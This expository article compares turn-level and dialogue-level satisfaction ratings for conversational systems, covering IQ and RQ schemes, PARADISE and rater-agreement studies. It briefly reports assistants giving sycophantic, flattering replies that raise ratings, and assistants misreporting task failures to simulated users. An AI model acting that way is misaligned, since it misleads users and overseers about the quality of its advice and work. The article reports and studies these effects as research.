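# Turn-level versus dialogue-level user satisfaction in conversational systems

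## What it means to be satisfied with a reply and with a conversation

A conversational system is a computer program that people talk or type to in ordinary language, such as the voice assistants Siri and Alexa or the chat assistant ChatGPT. The companies and researchers who build these systems can ask users how satisfied they are with one reply or with the whole conversation, and the two answers often differ. A user can find nearly every reply good and still leave annoyed because the one bad reply was about what mattered most to them.

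### Turns, tasks and dialogues

A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. A dialogue, also called a conversation or session, is the sequence of turns from first to last. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) uses these definitions.

A task is something the user wants to get done, and one dialogue may include several. *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a woman using her phone's assistant to plan a weekend near San Francisco. She asks about the weather in the city and then in nearby Mountain View. She asks for a hotel close to Mountain View, then for the cheapest ones, then for the third on the list, and finally for directions from the airport. That makes six turns and three tasks (weather, hotel,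 directions). Some turns depend on earlier ones. For example, the system can interpret "the cheapest ones" only if it uses the context of her hotel search. On the seventh turn, the system misrecognizes her speech and loses the context, so she has to start the hotel search again.

Kiseleva and colleagues argue that her satisfaction with the whole dialogue drops sharply at this point, even though the first six turns went well, and that a failure so near the end is probably the most frustrating kind. They inferred this from reading a commercial assistant's logs, not from ratings, so it is a hypothesis. Slightly under half of the dialogues in those logs contained more than one task.

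The boundary between tasks is often unclear. Bodigutla and colleagues describe a user who, in seven turns, buys cinema tickets, checks for rain, books a cab and cancels an appointment. These could be four tasks or one task of planning an evening out, and anyone judging whether the user succeeded must first decide which.

### Satisfaction, task success and reply quality

Kiseleva and colleagues borrow a definition of satisfaction as "the fulfillment of a specified desire or goal". Satisfaction defined this way sounds much like task success, but in practice the two need separate measurements. User satisfaction is the user's own judgment, normally given as a number on a scale. Task success is whether the system completed the task, such as booking a room in the right name for the right night. Reply quality is how good an outsider finds the reply, by standards such as accuracy and clarity.

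Users can rate a conversation highly even when it fails at their task. In an illustrative dialogue from Bodigutla and colleagues, a user tries to book a restaurant table. The system cannot handle the first restaurant, collects the party size, time and date for a second, and then reports that nothing matches. The user gets no booking but rates the conversation 4 out of 5.

People can judge a conversation satisfactory even when the assistant has failed at its task. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used language models to play the customers of an airline and a shop, and checked automatically whether the assistant had done what each customer needed. Three people who did not know the outcomes read and rated 150 of the transcripts. They rated 40 as satisfactory, but the assistant had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), nearly the same failure rate as across all 150 (57.3%). Because the raters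 were reading the conversations rather than taking part as customers, the result is only limited evidence about users' own satisfaction.

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected satisfaction ratings from the people who had held the conversations, each of whom talked to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. On the jobs with checkable steps, one assistant completed 55.7% of the steps and another 36.6%, yet the first scored 3.52 out of 6 for satisfaction and the second 3.73. That difference in satisfaction is small enough to be chance, but a lead of 19 percentage points in steps completed brought no visible gain. Across all seven assistants, though, those that completed more steps tended to get higher satisfaction scores. This result may be milder than the one in *GAUGE* partly because participants could see their progress on these jobs, while the transcript readers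 in *GAUGE* had to guess. An assistant can also hide a failure by misreporting it, which was fairly common in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a computer for simulated users.

Task success can depend on how it is judged. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers and compared their judgments of success with an automatic check of the final database. The customers called 70.6% of the interactions that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check accepts only one exact end state, but a customer may be happy with another.

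Satisfaction also differs from reply quality. The clearest case is *sycophantic* replies, which flatter users or take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), such replies raised participants' ratings of response quality by 0.375 points and lowered their stated willingness to repair a conflict by 0.530. Someone outside the conflict would be unlikely to call that good advice, but untrained outsiders may not notice the problem either. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) showed people replies to distressed posts on the forum site Reddit. Lay raters caught only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters agreed that the reply endorsed the writer's version of events. Conversely, a short recommendation that most judges would accept can disappoint a user who wanted detailed steps, as Wang, Guo and colleagues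 (2026) point out in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*.

Task success and reply quality can differ. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which also uses simulated users, describes tutoring in which the program runs and the worked answer is right, but the explanation of the step the learner asked about is wrong. In the opposite case, the reply is good but the task is not done, as when an assistant correctly refuses a refund the rules forbid and says why. Zhou and colleagues gave this outcome its own option in their questionnaire.

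### Four choices behind a satisfaction figure

A satisfaction score of 4.2 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing who did the rating, when they did it, whether they rated a single reply or a whole conversation, and how much of the conversation they took into account.

Users can rate their satisfaction with a turn, a task or a whole dialogue. Bodigutla and colleagues give a three-turn example in which a user orders a cab, hears the price and tries to cancel, but the system confirms the booking and charges $50. The turns score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, while the dialogue as a whole scores 1. Kiseleva and colleagues asked their 60 participants after each scenario how satisfied they were overall and then how satisfied they were with individual tasks, such as finding the hotel and getting directions.

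The rater may be the user, a lay reader, a trained expert or another language model, and these are not interchangeable. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as the participants, it scored the assistant 1.11 points higher than they did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again, on scales with at most five options.

A rating can only reflect what the user knows when giving it. A user may rate a booking confirmation 5 when it arrives and 1 ten minutes later, after noticing the wrong date. Asking after every reply captures the first impression but interrupts the conversation. PARADISE, an evaluation framework from the 1990s, relied on ratings given at the end of the conversation, which avoid the interruption but depend on memory. Users may have many replies to remember, since the ten-minute conversations that Gan and colleagues recorded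 typically ran to 15 to 25 turns.

A rater can judge a turn alone or in the context of earlier turns. For example, "What date would you like?" is a good reply on its own but a poor one if the user has already given the date twice. Experts use the Response Quality (RQ) scale to rate each turn separately and the Interaction Quality (IQ) scale to take the dialogue so far into account. Users who rate turns during the conversation can hardly avoid remembering the earlier ones.

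Studies often change several of these at once. In Bodigutla and colleagues' data, experts rated the turns and users rated the dialogues. If the ratings disagree, the cause could be the unit being rated, or experts and users could just judge differently.

### Notation and a running example

A dialogue has N turns, numbered t = 1, 2, …, N. The rating of turn t is s_t, and the rating of the whole dialogue is S.

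In each of the two invented conversations below, a user wants a double room for Friday and Saturday night and rates every reply from 1 to 5 as it arrives.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A, s_t | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Conversation B, s_t | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Conversation A contains a misunderstanding and a recovery. The assistant lists three hotels near the station with prices, then explains which include breakfast. The user picks one, and the assistant asks for the dates, which it already had. It then books the wrong weekend. When the user objects, it cancels the booking but asks for every detail again. On the sixth turn, it books the right room for the right nights and sends a confirmation.

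Conversation B starts just as well but gets worse. The assistant lists the hotels, answers the breakfast question, and repeats the dates and price correctly when the user chooses. It then asks how many guests there will be, though "double room" already implied two. On the fifth turn it reports that the room is no longer available and offers another at twice the price. The user asks for anything else on the list, gets an error message, and leaves without a room.

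Both conversations have the same six ratings in a different order. The example gives no value for S because researchers disagree about how a user gets from six ratings to one.

### Statistical and machine learning terms

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one goes up as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Pearson's version, written r, uses the numbers themselves, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. Neither changes if one rater always scores a point lower than the other. Correlation can also differ between single conversations and averages. In the study by Gan and colleagues, satisfaction and perceived task effectiveness correlate at 0.78 across 776 single conversations and at 0.96 across the averages of the seven assistants, since averaging removes most of the variation between individuals.

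Agreement between raters is how often two people give the same item the same label, and the usual statistics correct for agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators chose which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed 47.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.189. High agreement does not make a rating valid for every purpose. The three readers in *GAUGE* agreed well (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic), but their ratings correlated at −0.15 with task success.

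The F1 score measures how well a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, identifies one class, such as dissatisfied users. Precision is the share of items it assigns to that class that belong there, recall is the share of the class's items that it finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The simplest classifier that Kiseleva and colleagues tried was correct for 71% of dialogues, but 64% of users were satisfied, so always predicting satisfaction would have been correct about 64% of the time. For dissatisfied users, its precision was 70.5%, its recall 30.4% and its F1 42%. Studies also set the cut-off between classes differently. On a five-point scale, Bodigutla and colleagues count a 3 as satisfactory, but Wang and colleagues do not.

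In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. For a conversational system, the actions are replies, and the reward can be a satisfaction rating given after each turn or once at the end of the conversation. Some authors, including Zhou and colleagues, also use "reward" for the pass-or-fail result of an automatic test, even when it isn't used for training.

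## Collecting ratings turn by turn

There are three ways to get a rating for every turn. The user can rate each reply as it arrives, the user can review the finished conversation and rate each turn, or someone else can rate the turns from a recording or transcript.

### Asking the user after every reply

Users' own ratings, given at the moment of each reply, are hard to collect outside a laboratory, though they seem the natural choice. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) describes a 2009 experiment by Klaus-Peter Engelbrecht and colleagues in which people talked to a restaurant information service run by a hidden human operator (a "Wizard-of-Oz" set-up). After each step, the dialogue paused until they chose one of five labels from "bad" to "excellent". The participants followed scripts, so all the conversations for a given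 scenario were equally long.

Real callers have less patience for rating each exchange, since most only want a quick answer, and some may not call again if asked to do it. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, point out that someone phoning an information line would have to press a key or speak a score after every exchange. This makes the call longer and more expensive, and it can change how the dialogue goes. The interruption is smaller on a screen, especially with a thumbs button that users can ignore.

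Studies that need a rating for every turn tend to pay people to carry out invented tasks in a laboratory. These participants have less at stake than real users. Someone who does not need a bus, for example, loses nothing when the system gives the wrong time. They also have many turns to rate. In the laboratory data that Ultes and colleagues used, 38 people made 128 calls with 2,897 exchanges, or about 76 exchanges per person.

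Repeated rating can also change the experience itself. Nordqvist (2026), in *Frequent rating requests can change how customers experience a service*, reports on research that Stephanie Hong and Ed O'Brien published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in September 2026. They ran eight studies and eight supplemental replications with a total of 16,311 participants. Repeated rating drew people's attention to small differences over time. When an experience was getting less appealing, enjoyment fell faster among those who kept rating it. When it was getting better, rating could make the improvement more noticeable. Hong and O'Brien checked whether irritation at the questions explained some of these results, and in most of those cases it did not.

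Nordqvist's examples are games, food, songs, videos and artwork, so applying the finding to conversations with an assistant is a guess. A user who is trying to book a room already has a reason to notice when things go wrong, and the extra attention might add little. If the effect does apply, live ratings would exaggerate the decline in Conversation B and could also make the recovery at the end of Conversation A look better than it would have felt to a user who wasn't asked for ratings.

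Asking people to rate parts of an experience can also change how they rate the whole. Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, found that customers who rated several aspects of a poor experience gave it a higher and less accurate overall rating. Those customers rated aspects of an experience rather than successive moments in it, so the comparison with turn ratings is loose. Still, researchers who want both turn ratings and a dialogue rating from the same people should not assume that giving the turn ratings leaves the dialogue rating unchanged. They can check by asking a random group of users only the final question and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

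### Replaying the finished conversation

The user can instead finish the conversation undisturbed, then listen to the recording or read the transcript and rate each turn. Rating the turns afterwards cannot change the user's experience of the conversation, but it can influence their overall rating, so it is safer to ask for the overall rating before the user reviews the turns.

Replaying roughly doubles the time a user has to spend, and few people outside a paid study would listen to their own call to a bus line again. Users also rate the replayed turns knowing how the conversation ended. On the third turn of Conversation B, the assistant repeats the dates and the price correctly, and the user gives it a 5. On replay, the same user knows that the room will turn out to be gone two turns later, and may rate the turn much lower.

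Whether that counts as a distortion depends on the purpose. Detecting when users are about to give up requires ratings given at the time, but hindsight may help identify the replies that made users dissatisfied. Participants in the two laboratory studies above rated while they talked, so their data cannot show how much difference hindsight makes.

### Interaction Quality: experts who keep the history in mind

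Outside raters don't interrupt the conversation, and they can work from recordings of real users, such as people looking for a bus. But their ratings are someone else's opinion of how the user felt. Schmitt and colleagues held that only users can determine their own satisfaction, so they called the experts' rating Interaction Quality (IQ) instead. They also saw an advantage in using experts. A user's score may reflect a dislike of the synthetic voice or of talking machines in general, and they expected experts to set such things aside and judge how the dialogue was going.

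The experts in this case were three advanced students of computer science and engineering. They rated 200 calls made in 2006 to Let's Go, a telephone service that gives bus times in Pittsburgh. The calls contained 4,885 exchanges, each made up of a system prompt followed by the caller's response. This order is the reverse of a turn's, so the raters heard how the caller reacted before they scored the prompt.

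The guidelines work like this:

1. Every call starts at 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the caller's first input also gets a 5, because nothing has had a chance to go wrong.
2. The rater scores each exchange with the earlier ones in mind. The score normally moves by one point at most from one exchange to the next.
3. It may drop by two points if the caller suddenly becomes angry or frustrated, and straight to 1 if the dialogue collapses, for instance when the caller understandably hangs up.
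4. It may rise by two points if callers realize that they caused the trouble themselves, change their approach and succeed.
5. After a long bad stretch, the rater should raise the score more slowly and judge the rest of the call more critically.
6. If the caller moves on to an independent query, the rater disregards the earlier history, but gives the first exchange of the new query the same score as the last exchange of the old one.

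Under the guidelines, anger lowers the score only if the rater thinks the dialogue caused it. A request for help doesn't necessarily lower the score, and neither does a message that the question is out of scope, since the caller has at least had an answer.

The final IQ score is the median of the three raters' scores. Schmitt and colleagues could not use a majority vote because all three raters gave different scores in 21% of the exchanges. They also tried the mean, rounded to a whole number. If the raters give 5, 4 and 1, the rounded mean is 3, which nobody chose, while the median is 4. Over the whole set, the median matched an individual rater's score 70% of the time, and the rounded mean did so 61% of the time.

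Even with guidelines, the raters often gave different scores. Their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, although their scores rose and fell together fairly closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues, in *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus*, later had 201 calls from 2007 rated under the same guidelines and reported a kappa of 0.50, against 0.54 for the original 200 calls. The 0.54 is higher than the 0.31 for the same ratings because it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two raters are only a point or two apart, so the two kinds of kappa can't be compared directly between papers.

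Without such guidelines, raters can differ much more. Schmitt and colleagues wrote theirs in response to work by Ryuichiro Higashinaka and colleagues (2010), who had two experts score every turn of a set of dialogues from 1 to 7. The experts judged how smooth the conversation was, how close the user felt to the system, and how willing the user was to continue. Schmitt and colleagues report that the correlations between the two experts' scores ranged from 0.04, which is almost no relationship, to 0.32.

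The guidelines probably account for some of the rise to 0.72, but the comparison overstates their effect. Closeness is vaguer to judge than whether a bus enquiry is going well. Some of the improvement also follows from the rules themselves, since two raters who must start at 5 and move one step at a time will produce similar curves for a failing call even if they disagree about many of the individual prompts.

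### How close experts come to users

The 38 laboratory participants rated their own calls to Let's Go as they went along, and experts rated the same calls afterwards using IQ. Ultes and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings in 2013 and found a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5. The ratings still differed significantly, which is possible because experts and users can largely agree on which exchanges were better but use the rating scale differently.

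A second test by Ultes and colleagues had a similar result. They trained classifiers on the experts' scores and checked how well these predicted the users' scores. The type of classifier that did best when trained on users' own scores correctly identified, on average, 50% of the exchanges at each of the five levels. When trained on experts' scores, it identified 34%, compared with 20% for guessing. Its correlation with the users' scores hardly changed (0.59 instead of 0.61), which suggests that the expert scores preserved the order of the users' scores but lost much of the information about their exact level.

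Ultes and colleagues concluded that expert ratings are similar enough to users' ratings to replace them for most purposes, and recommended them because they are much cheaper. That is reasonable for their intended use, a system that changes its behaviour when a call is going badly. It is harder to accept for reporting how satisfied users are, because that depends on the absolute level of the ratings. The 0.66 is also less certain than a sample of 2,897 exchanges would suggest, because the exchanges came from 38 people using one bus service, neighbouring exchanges in a call are not independent, and both users' and experts' ratings started at 5 in every call.

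The system's age also matters, because the faults of a telephone system from the 2000s were easy to hear. In one of the 2006 calls, the caller asked for the 28X bus and the system offered the 56C, then proposed departures at 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. to someone who wanted to travel at 7 a.m. It finally reported that the airport and the airport were the same stop, and the caller hung up soon afterwards. An outsider can easily tell that this caller was unhappy. The faults of language model assistants can be harder to notice. Chi and colleagues' lay raters often missed one-sided replies, and users may miss such faults too. The correlation of 0.66 could therefore be higher or lower today.

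### Response Quality: each reply on its own

Unlike the bus line, Amazon's Alexa covers many domains, and a user may ask for music, the weather and a calendar change within a minute. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, tried IQ on such conversations and replaced it with a scheme called Response Quality (RQ). They argued that IQ puts a heavy mental load on annotators, who must keep a running account of the dialogue, and that it obscures which turn was defective, because each score depends partly on the ones before it. They also doubted that rules developed on single-domain conversations would suit those that span several domains.

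RQ also runs from 1 to 5, but it rates how far the reply satisfied the user's goal. A 1 means the system did not understand the goal, a 3 that it partly satisfied it, and a 5 that it satisfied it completely. Annotators still hear the whole conversation, so they can know, for example, that the user has already given the date. Bodigutla and colleagues also told them to use what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request or sounding annoyed. Annotators do not have to factor the quality of earlier turns into the current score.

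The sixth turn of Conversation A shows how RQ and IQ differ. The assistant has just booked the right room for the right nights and sent a confirmation, which completely satisfies the user's goal, so RQ is 5. An IQ rater could give a 5 only if the score had been at least 4 after the fifth turn. By then the assistant has asked for dates it already had, booked the wrong weekend, and asked for every detail again. A rater who takes off a point for each fault has reached 2 and can now give at most 3. A lenient rater who overlooks one fault has reached 3 and can give at most 4. The exception that allows a two-point rise does not apply because the assistant, not the user, caused the trouble.

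Here are scores that a careful rater might give to the whole conversation under each scheme:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IQ | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The lowest RQ score falls on the fourth turn, where the assistant booked the wrong weekend. The lowest IQ score comes one turn later. The biggest drop in IQ does not identify the mistake either, because the score falls by one point on each of three consecutive turns. An engineer who wants to find the reply to fix would do better with RQ. IQ is more useful for deciding during a call whether to bring in a human operator, one of the uses Schmitt and colleagues proposed for it.

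Moving between domains makes the problem worse. In a sample conversation that the Amazon team wrote, Alexa plays the music the user asked for. The user then asks it to cancel an evening appointment, and it replies that it doesn't know that one. RQ for this reply is 1 or 2. Under the IQ guidelines, the appointment is a new query, so its first exchange keeps the previous score of 5. A rater who counts the refusal as the query's second exchange would still normally go no lower than 4. The rule may do little harm when a caller asks about two buses in a row, but here a complete failure barely lowers the score, if at all.

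To test the Response Quality (RQ) and Interaction Quality (IQ) schemes, Bodigutla and colleagues gave eight users 30 set goals from eight Alexa domains. The users rated each reply for 15 of the goals and the interaction so far for the other 15. Annotators then scored 950 turns from the first set of goals with RQ and 700 turns from the second set with IQ.

| | Agreement between annotators | Correlation with users' turn ratings |
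|---|---|---|
| RQ | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| IQ | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The gap is very large and probably overstates the advantage of RQ. Users answered a different question and pursued different goals in each half, so the annotation scheme was not the only thing that changed. In six of the eight domains, a request normally contains everything the system needs, and it is usually obvious whether Alexa did what was asked, such as playing a song. RQ annotators could also consider the user's next message, and an immediately repeated request is a fairly clear sign that the reply failed.

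The IQ correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 are also strangely low. The students who rated the bus calls reached a correlation of 0.72 with each other, and experts in the laboratory study reached 0.66 with users. Crossing domains may explain the drop, as Bodigutla and colleagues believe, but so could less practice with the guidelines. The result supports using RQ for short requests to a voice assistant. It is much weaker evidence for using RQ in long conversations on a single problem, where a user's patience depends on what has already happened.

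### Rating turns and dialogues together

In the studies described so far, raters scored only turns. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hired 40 annotators to rate both the turns and the whole dialogue. Their dataset, User Satisfaction Simulation (USS), contains 6,800 dialogues from five existing collections. Almost half come from a Chinese online shop's customer service. The rest are in English and cover bookings and other everyday tasks, film recommendations and film preferences. The same kind of rater judged both levels, so a difference between the two ratings cannot come from comparing experts' ratings with users' ratings.

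The annotators read each dialogue as text and scored the user's satisfaction at every user message, using only what came before it. In RQ, by contrast, the annotator may use the next message as evidence. Sun and colleagues wanted to predict what a user would do next, and a rating based on the user's reaction would have revealed it. The annotators then rated the dialogue as a whole. At least three people rated every turn and dialogue, and a fourth checked the cases in which all three disagreed.

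The scale resembles RQ except near the top, where USS also takes account of effort:

| Score | IQ | RQ | USS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Does not understand the goal | Neither understands nor fulfils the request |
| 2 | Poor | Understands the goal but does nothing to satisfy it | Understands the request but does nothing to satisfy it |
| 3 | Fair | Partly satisfies the goal | Partly satisfies the request, or explains how to fulfil it |
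| 4 | Good | Mostly satisfies the goal | Satisfies the request, but with unneeded information or extra turns |
| 5 | Excellent | Completely satisfies the goal | Satisfies the request completely and efficiently |

The same rating therefore means different things in different datasets, and sometimes within one dataset. In the IQ guidelines, a 3 is "fair", but the paper on the extended set of bus calls describes it as "unsatisfied". Anyone who sorts ratings into satisfied and dissatisfied has to decide where a 3 belongs.

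About 83% of the USS turn ratings are 3, the middle of the scale, and fewer than 1% are 1 or 5. In the 2006 bus calls, only 18% of the final IQ scores were 3, and 5 was the most common. Part of the difference must come from the conversations, but the instructions also matter. Under the IQ instructions, a conversation counts as excellent until something goes wrong, whereas the middle USS score is labelled "normal", which easily fits a clarifying question or a partial answer.

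USS is awkward to use because so many of its scores are identical. A program that always answered 3 would be right about 83% of the time but would never find a dissatisfied user. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574, even after Sun and colleagues removed the work of annotators whose ratings were inconsistent with the others'.

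The dialogues are not typical either, because Sun and colleagues used a program that detects emotion in text to keep only conversations with signs of anger, disgust, fear or sadness. This gave them more problematic conversations to study, but the average rating in USS cannot be used to estimate how satisfied users normally are. In some of the collections, people had also typed the system's side of the conversation. The annotators scored every turn before they scored the dialogue. If rating the parts changes the rating of the whole, as it did for Mehr and Simmons's customers, the dialogue scores in USS may be closer to the turn scores than they would be if separate people had scored the dialogues.

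## Collecting one rating for the whole conversation

The most direct way to measure users' satisfaction with a whole conversation is to ask them for a rating when it ends. This doesn't interrupt the conversation, and users decide how much each turn matters. But a single rating gives little information about what went wrong, people use rating scales very differently, and many users leave before they see the question.

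### The PARADISE questionnaire

The best-known method comes from *PARADISE*, a 1997 paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs. It proposed surveying users after each conversation and then calculating which measurable features of the conversations, such as length or misunderstandings, went with high satisfaction.

A study from the same year used the method on a working system. Walker, Hindle and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, had 12 people phone Elvis, a program that read out email, three times each. After each call, the users answered nine questions on a web page:

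| Item | What it asked |
|---|---|
| Speech output | Was Elvis easy to understand? |
| Speech recognition | Did Elvis understand the user? |
| Task ease | Was the message easy to find? |
| Pace | Was the pace appropriate? |
| User expertise | Did the user know what they could say at each point? |
| System response | How often was Elvis slow to reply? |
| Expected behaviour | Did Elvis work as the user expected? |
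| Comparison | How did it compare with touch-tone voicemail? |
| Future use | Would the user regularly get email this way when away from their desk? |

Most questions had five possible answers, for example from "almost never" to "almost always", which the researchers converted to numbers from 1 to 5. They added the nine numbers to get the satisfaction score for the call. Litman and Pan later left out the voicemail question in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, so their totals ran from 8 to 40.

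None of the nine questions asks how satisfied the user was. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), repeat an objection by Hone and Graham that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The Elvis results give some reason to doubt that they do. Half the users had a version that asked for one piece of information at a time, and the other half had one that let them speak more freely. The total scores did not differ significantly, but users of the freer version were more likely to find the pace too slow and to feel misunderstood.

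### The PARADISE formula

PARADISE treats satisfaction as the result of succeeding at the task, minus the trouble it took:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

- κ is task success. Researchers list the facts that the user and the system must exchange, such as the departure city and the time of the train, and count how many were right at the end. They then correct for chance with the kappa formula. In an invented example from Walker and colleagues, 79.5% of the values are right and chance would give 7.9%, so κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777.
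- Each cᵢ is a dialogue cost, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding.
- N converts a measurement to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average. This puts seconds, turns and κ on a common scale.
- α and the wᵢ are weights. Linear regression finds the weights that bring the formula as close as possible to the users' survey scores.

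Walker and colleagues illustrate the fitting with 16 invented users who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The result is 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs). Two of the users succeed completely, one with 10 repair utterances and the other with 30. The formula gives them 0.83 and −0.44, which convert to predicted ratings of 4.3 and 1.9. Their actual ratings are 4 and 1. The formula leaves out the total number of utterances because that number correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs and so adds almost nothing.

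Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction from logs without surveying anyone. The formula explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction for the invented conversations, but it fits real ones less well. Litman and Pan tested TOOT, a telephone service for train times, with 20 users. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues fitted the formula to calls to travel-planning systems from a US defence research programme (*DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, 2002).

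| System | Calls | What went with higher satisfaction | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elvis, 1997 | 36 | Better speech recognition, fewer user turns | 42% |
| TOOT, 1999 | 80 | Better speech recognition, task success, less time | 55% |
| Communicator, 2000 | 662 | Task completion, better speech recognition, less time, longer system turns | 38% |
| Communicator, 2001 | 1,242 | Less time, more words per system turn, task completion, better speech recognition and two smaller factors | 27% |

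Task success is missing from the Elvis row because users completed the task in 33 of the 36 calls. A factor that barely varies can't explain why some users were more satisfied than others, even if failure would have made all of them very dissatisfied.

### Why the weights often fail for other users

Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, concluded that their models generalized well across three systems. Their results, reproduced in the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), only partly support this. A model fitted to Elvis calls explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction with TOOT and 36% with a voice-dialling system called ANNIE. But another model explained 47% of the variation among novices and only 4% among experienced ANNIE users.

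One likely reason is that beginners and experienced users have different problems. Users of the freer version of Elvis scored 2.33 out of 5 for knowing what they could say on their first task, and 3.67 by their third. Weights fitted to the first calls would partly reflect confusion that later faded. Z-scores add to the problem because they compare each call with the average of its own group, so ten repairs might be better than average for beginners and far worse than average for experts. The experienced users may also have all been about equally satisfied, leaving little variation for any model to explain.

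The weights can differ even for the same task. Hajdinjak and Mihelič tested a weather service on 76 callers while a hidden person ran the conversation, and on 68 callers after software took over that job (a person still interpreted the callers' speech). In the first experiment, satisfaction depended mostly on how often the service had no data to give. In the second, the predictors were task success, time taken and how often the system checked earlier information. The two formulas had no predictor in common. Removing about a tenth of the data as outliers inflated the fits from 44% and 18% to 58% and 26%.

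Walker and colleagues themselves warned in 1997 against applying one system's weights to another. Collecting new ratings from every important group of users is safer, though ratings of whole conversations can be scarce. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) had only 3.5% as many whole-conversation ratings as single-turn ratings.

### PARADISE and a coding assistant

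In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied PARADISE to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. They hired 49 programmers to check a medical records program against 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The programmers discussed each requirement with Copilot and rated how far they agreed with its verdict, its reasoning and the code it pointed to. They also filled in a satisfaction survey. Discarding 15 low-quality responses left 34 conversations, with 406 turns in total.

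The programmers agreed with Copilot far more often than they should have. Their average agreement was about 3.3 out of 4 on all three points, but Copilot's F1 against answers prepared by two experts was only 0.381 for the verdicts and 0.203 for the code locations. For a requirement that the program have procedures for creating passwords, Copilot cited a file that resets passwords, and the participant strongly agreed.

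For the regression, the researchers started with 21 possible predictors and 32 conversations and removed the least significant predictor until three remained:

N(satisfaction) = −0.583 · N(words per reply) − 0.485 · N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 · N(proactive turns)

Users were less satisfied when replies were long and when Copilot gave information in many turns, and more satisfied when it took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor to be removed, and Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being correct did not drive satisfaction. They warn against training an assistant to maximize this formula because this could make its wrong answers more convincing.

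The regression is weak evidence for that conclusion. With 32 conversations, even a fairly important effect of task success could fail to reach significance, and its p-value was 0.134. The full set of predictors explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but 21 columns of random numbers would explain 68% on average (21/31). The number of information-giving turns also correlates at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may simply have disliked long conversations. The high agreement with wrong answers is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the regression.

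Reply length had the opposite effect in the 2001 Communicator calls, where more words per system turn went with higher satisfaction (a weight of 0.41). Perhaps a long turn on the phone usually meant that the system had found some flights, while a programmer given up to 877 words had to search them for the answer. Whatever the reason, a designer can't apply the 2001 weight to a chat assistant.

### Choosing the question and the moment

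A survey with several questions can show what users disliked, and misunderstanding one question affects the result less. A single question is quicker, which matters when users are unpaid. A good compromise is to ask directly about overall satisfaction and keep the other questions separate. For example, *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), a study of a spoken health information system, uses separate questions for usefulness, ease of use, trust, intention to use the system and overall satisfaction. It also includes a question about satisfaction with the World Health Organization's website, which gives some idea of whether a low score comes from a bad system or a harsh rater.

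Willingness to use a system again differs from satisfaction. Someone may be happy with today's booking but have no further trips to plan, or may dislike a company's assistant but have no other way to reach the company. In Hajdinjak and Mihelič's first experiment, the measured features of the conversation explained less than 10% of the variation in answers about future use, perhaps because those answers depended largely on things outside the conversation, such as how often someone needs a weather forecast.

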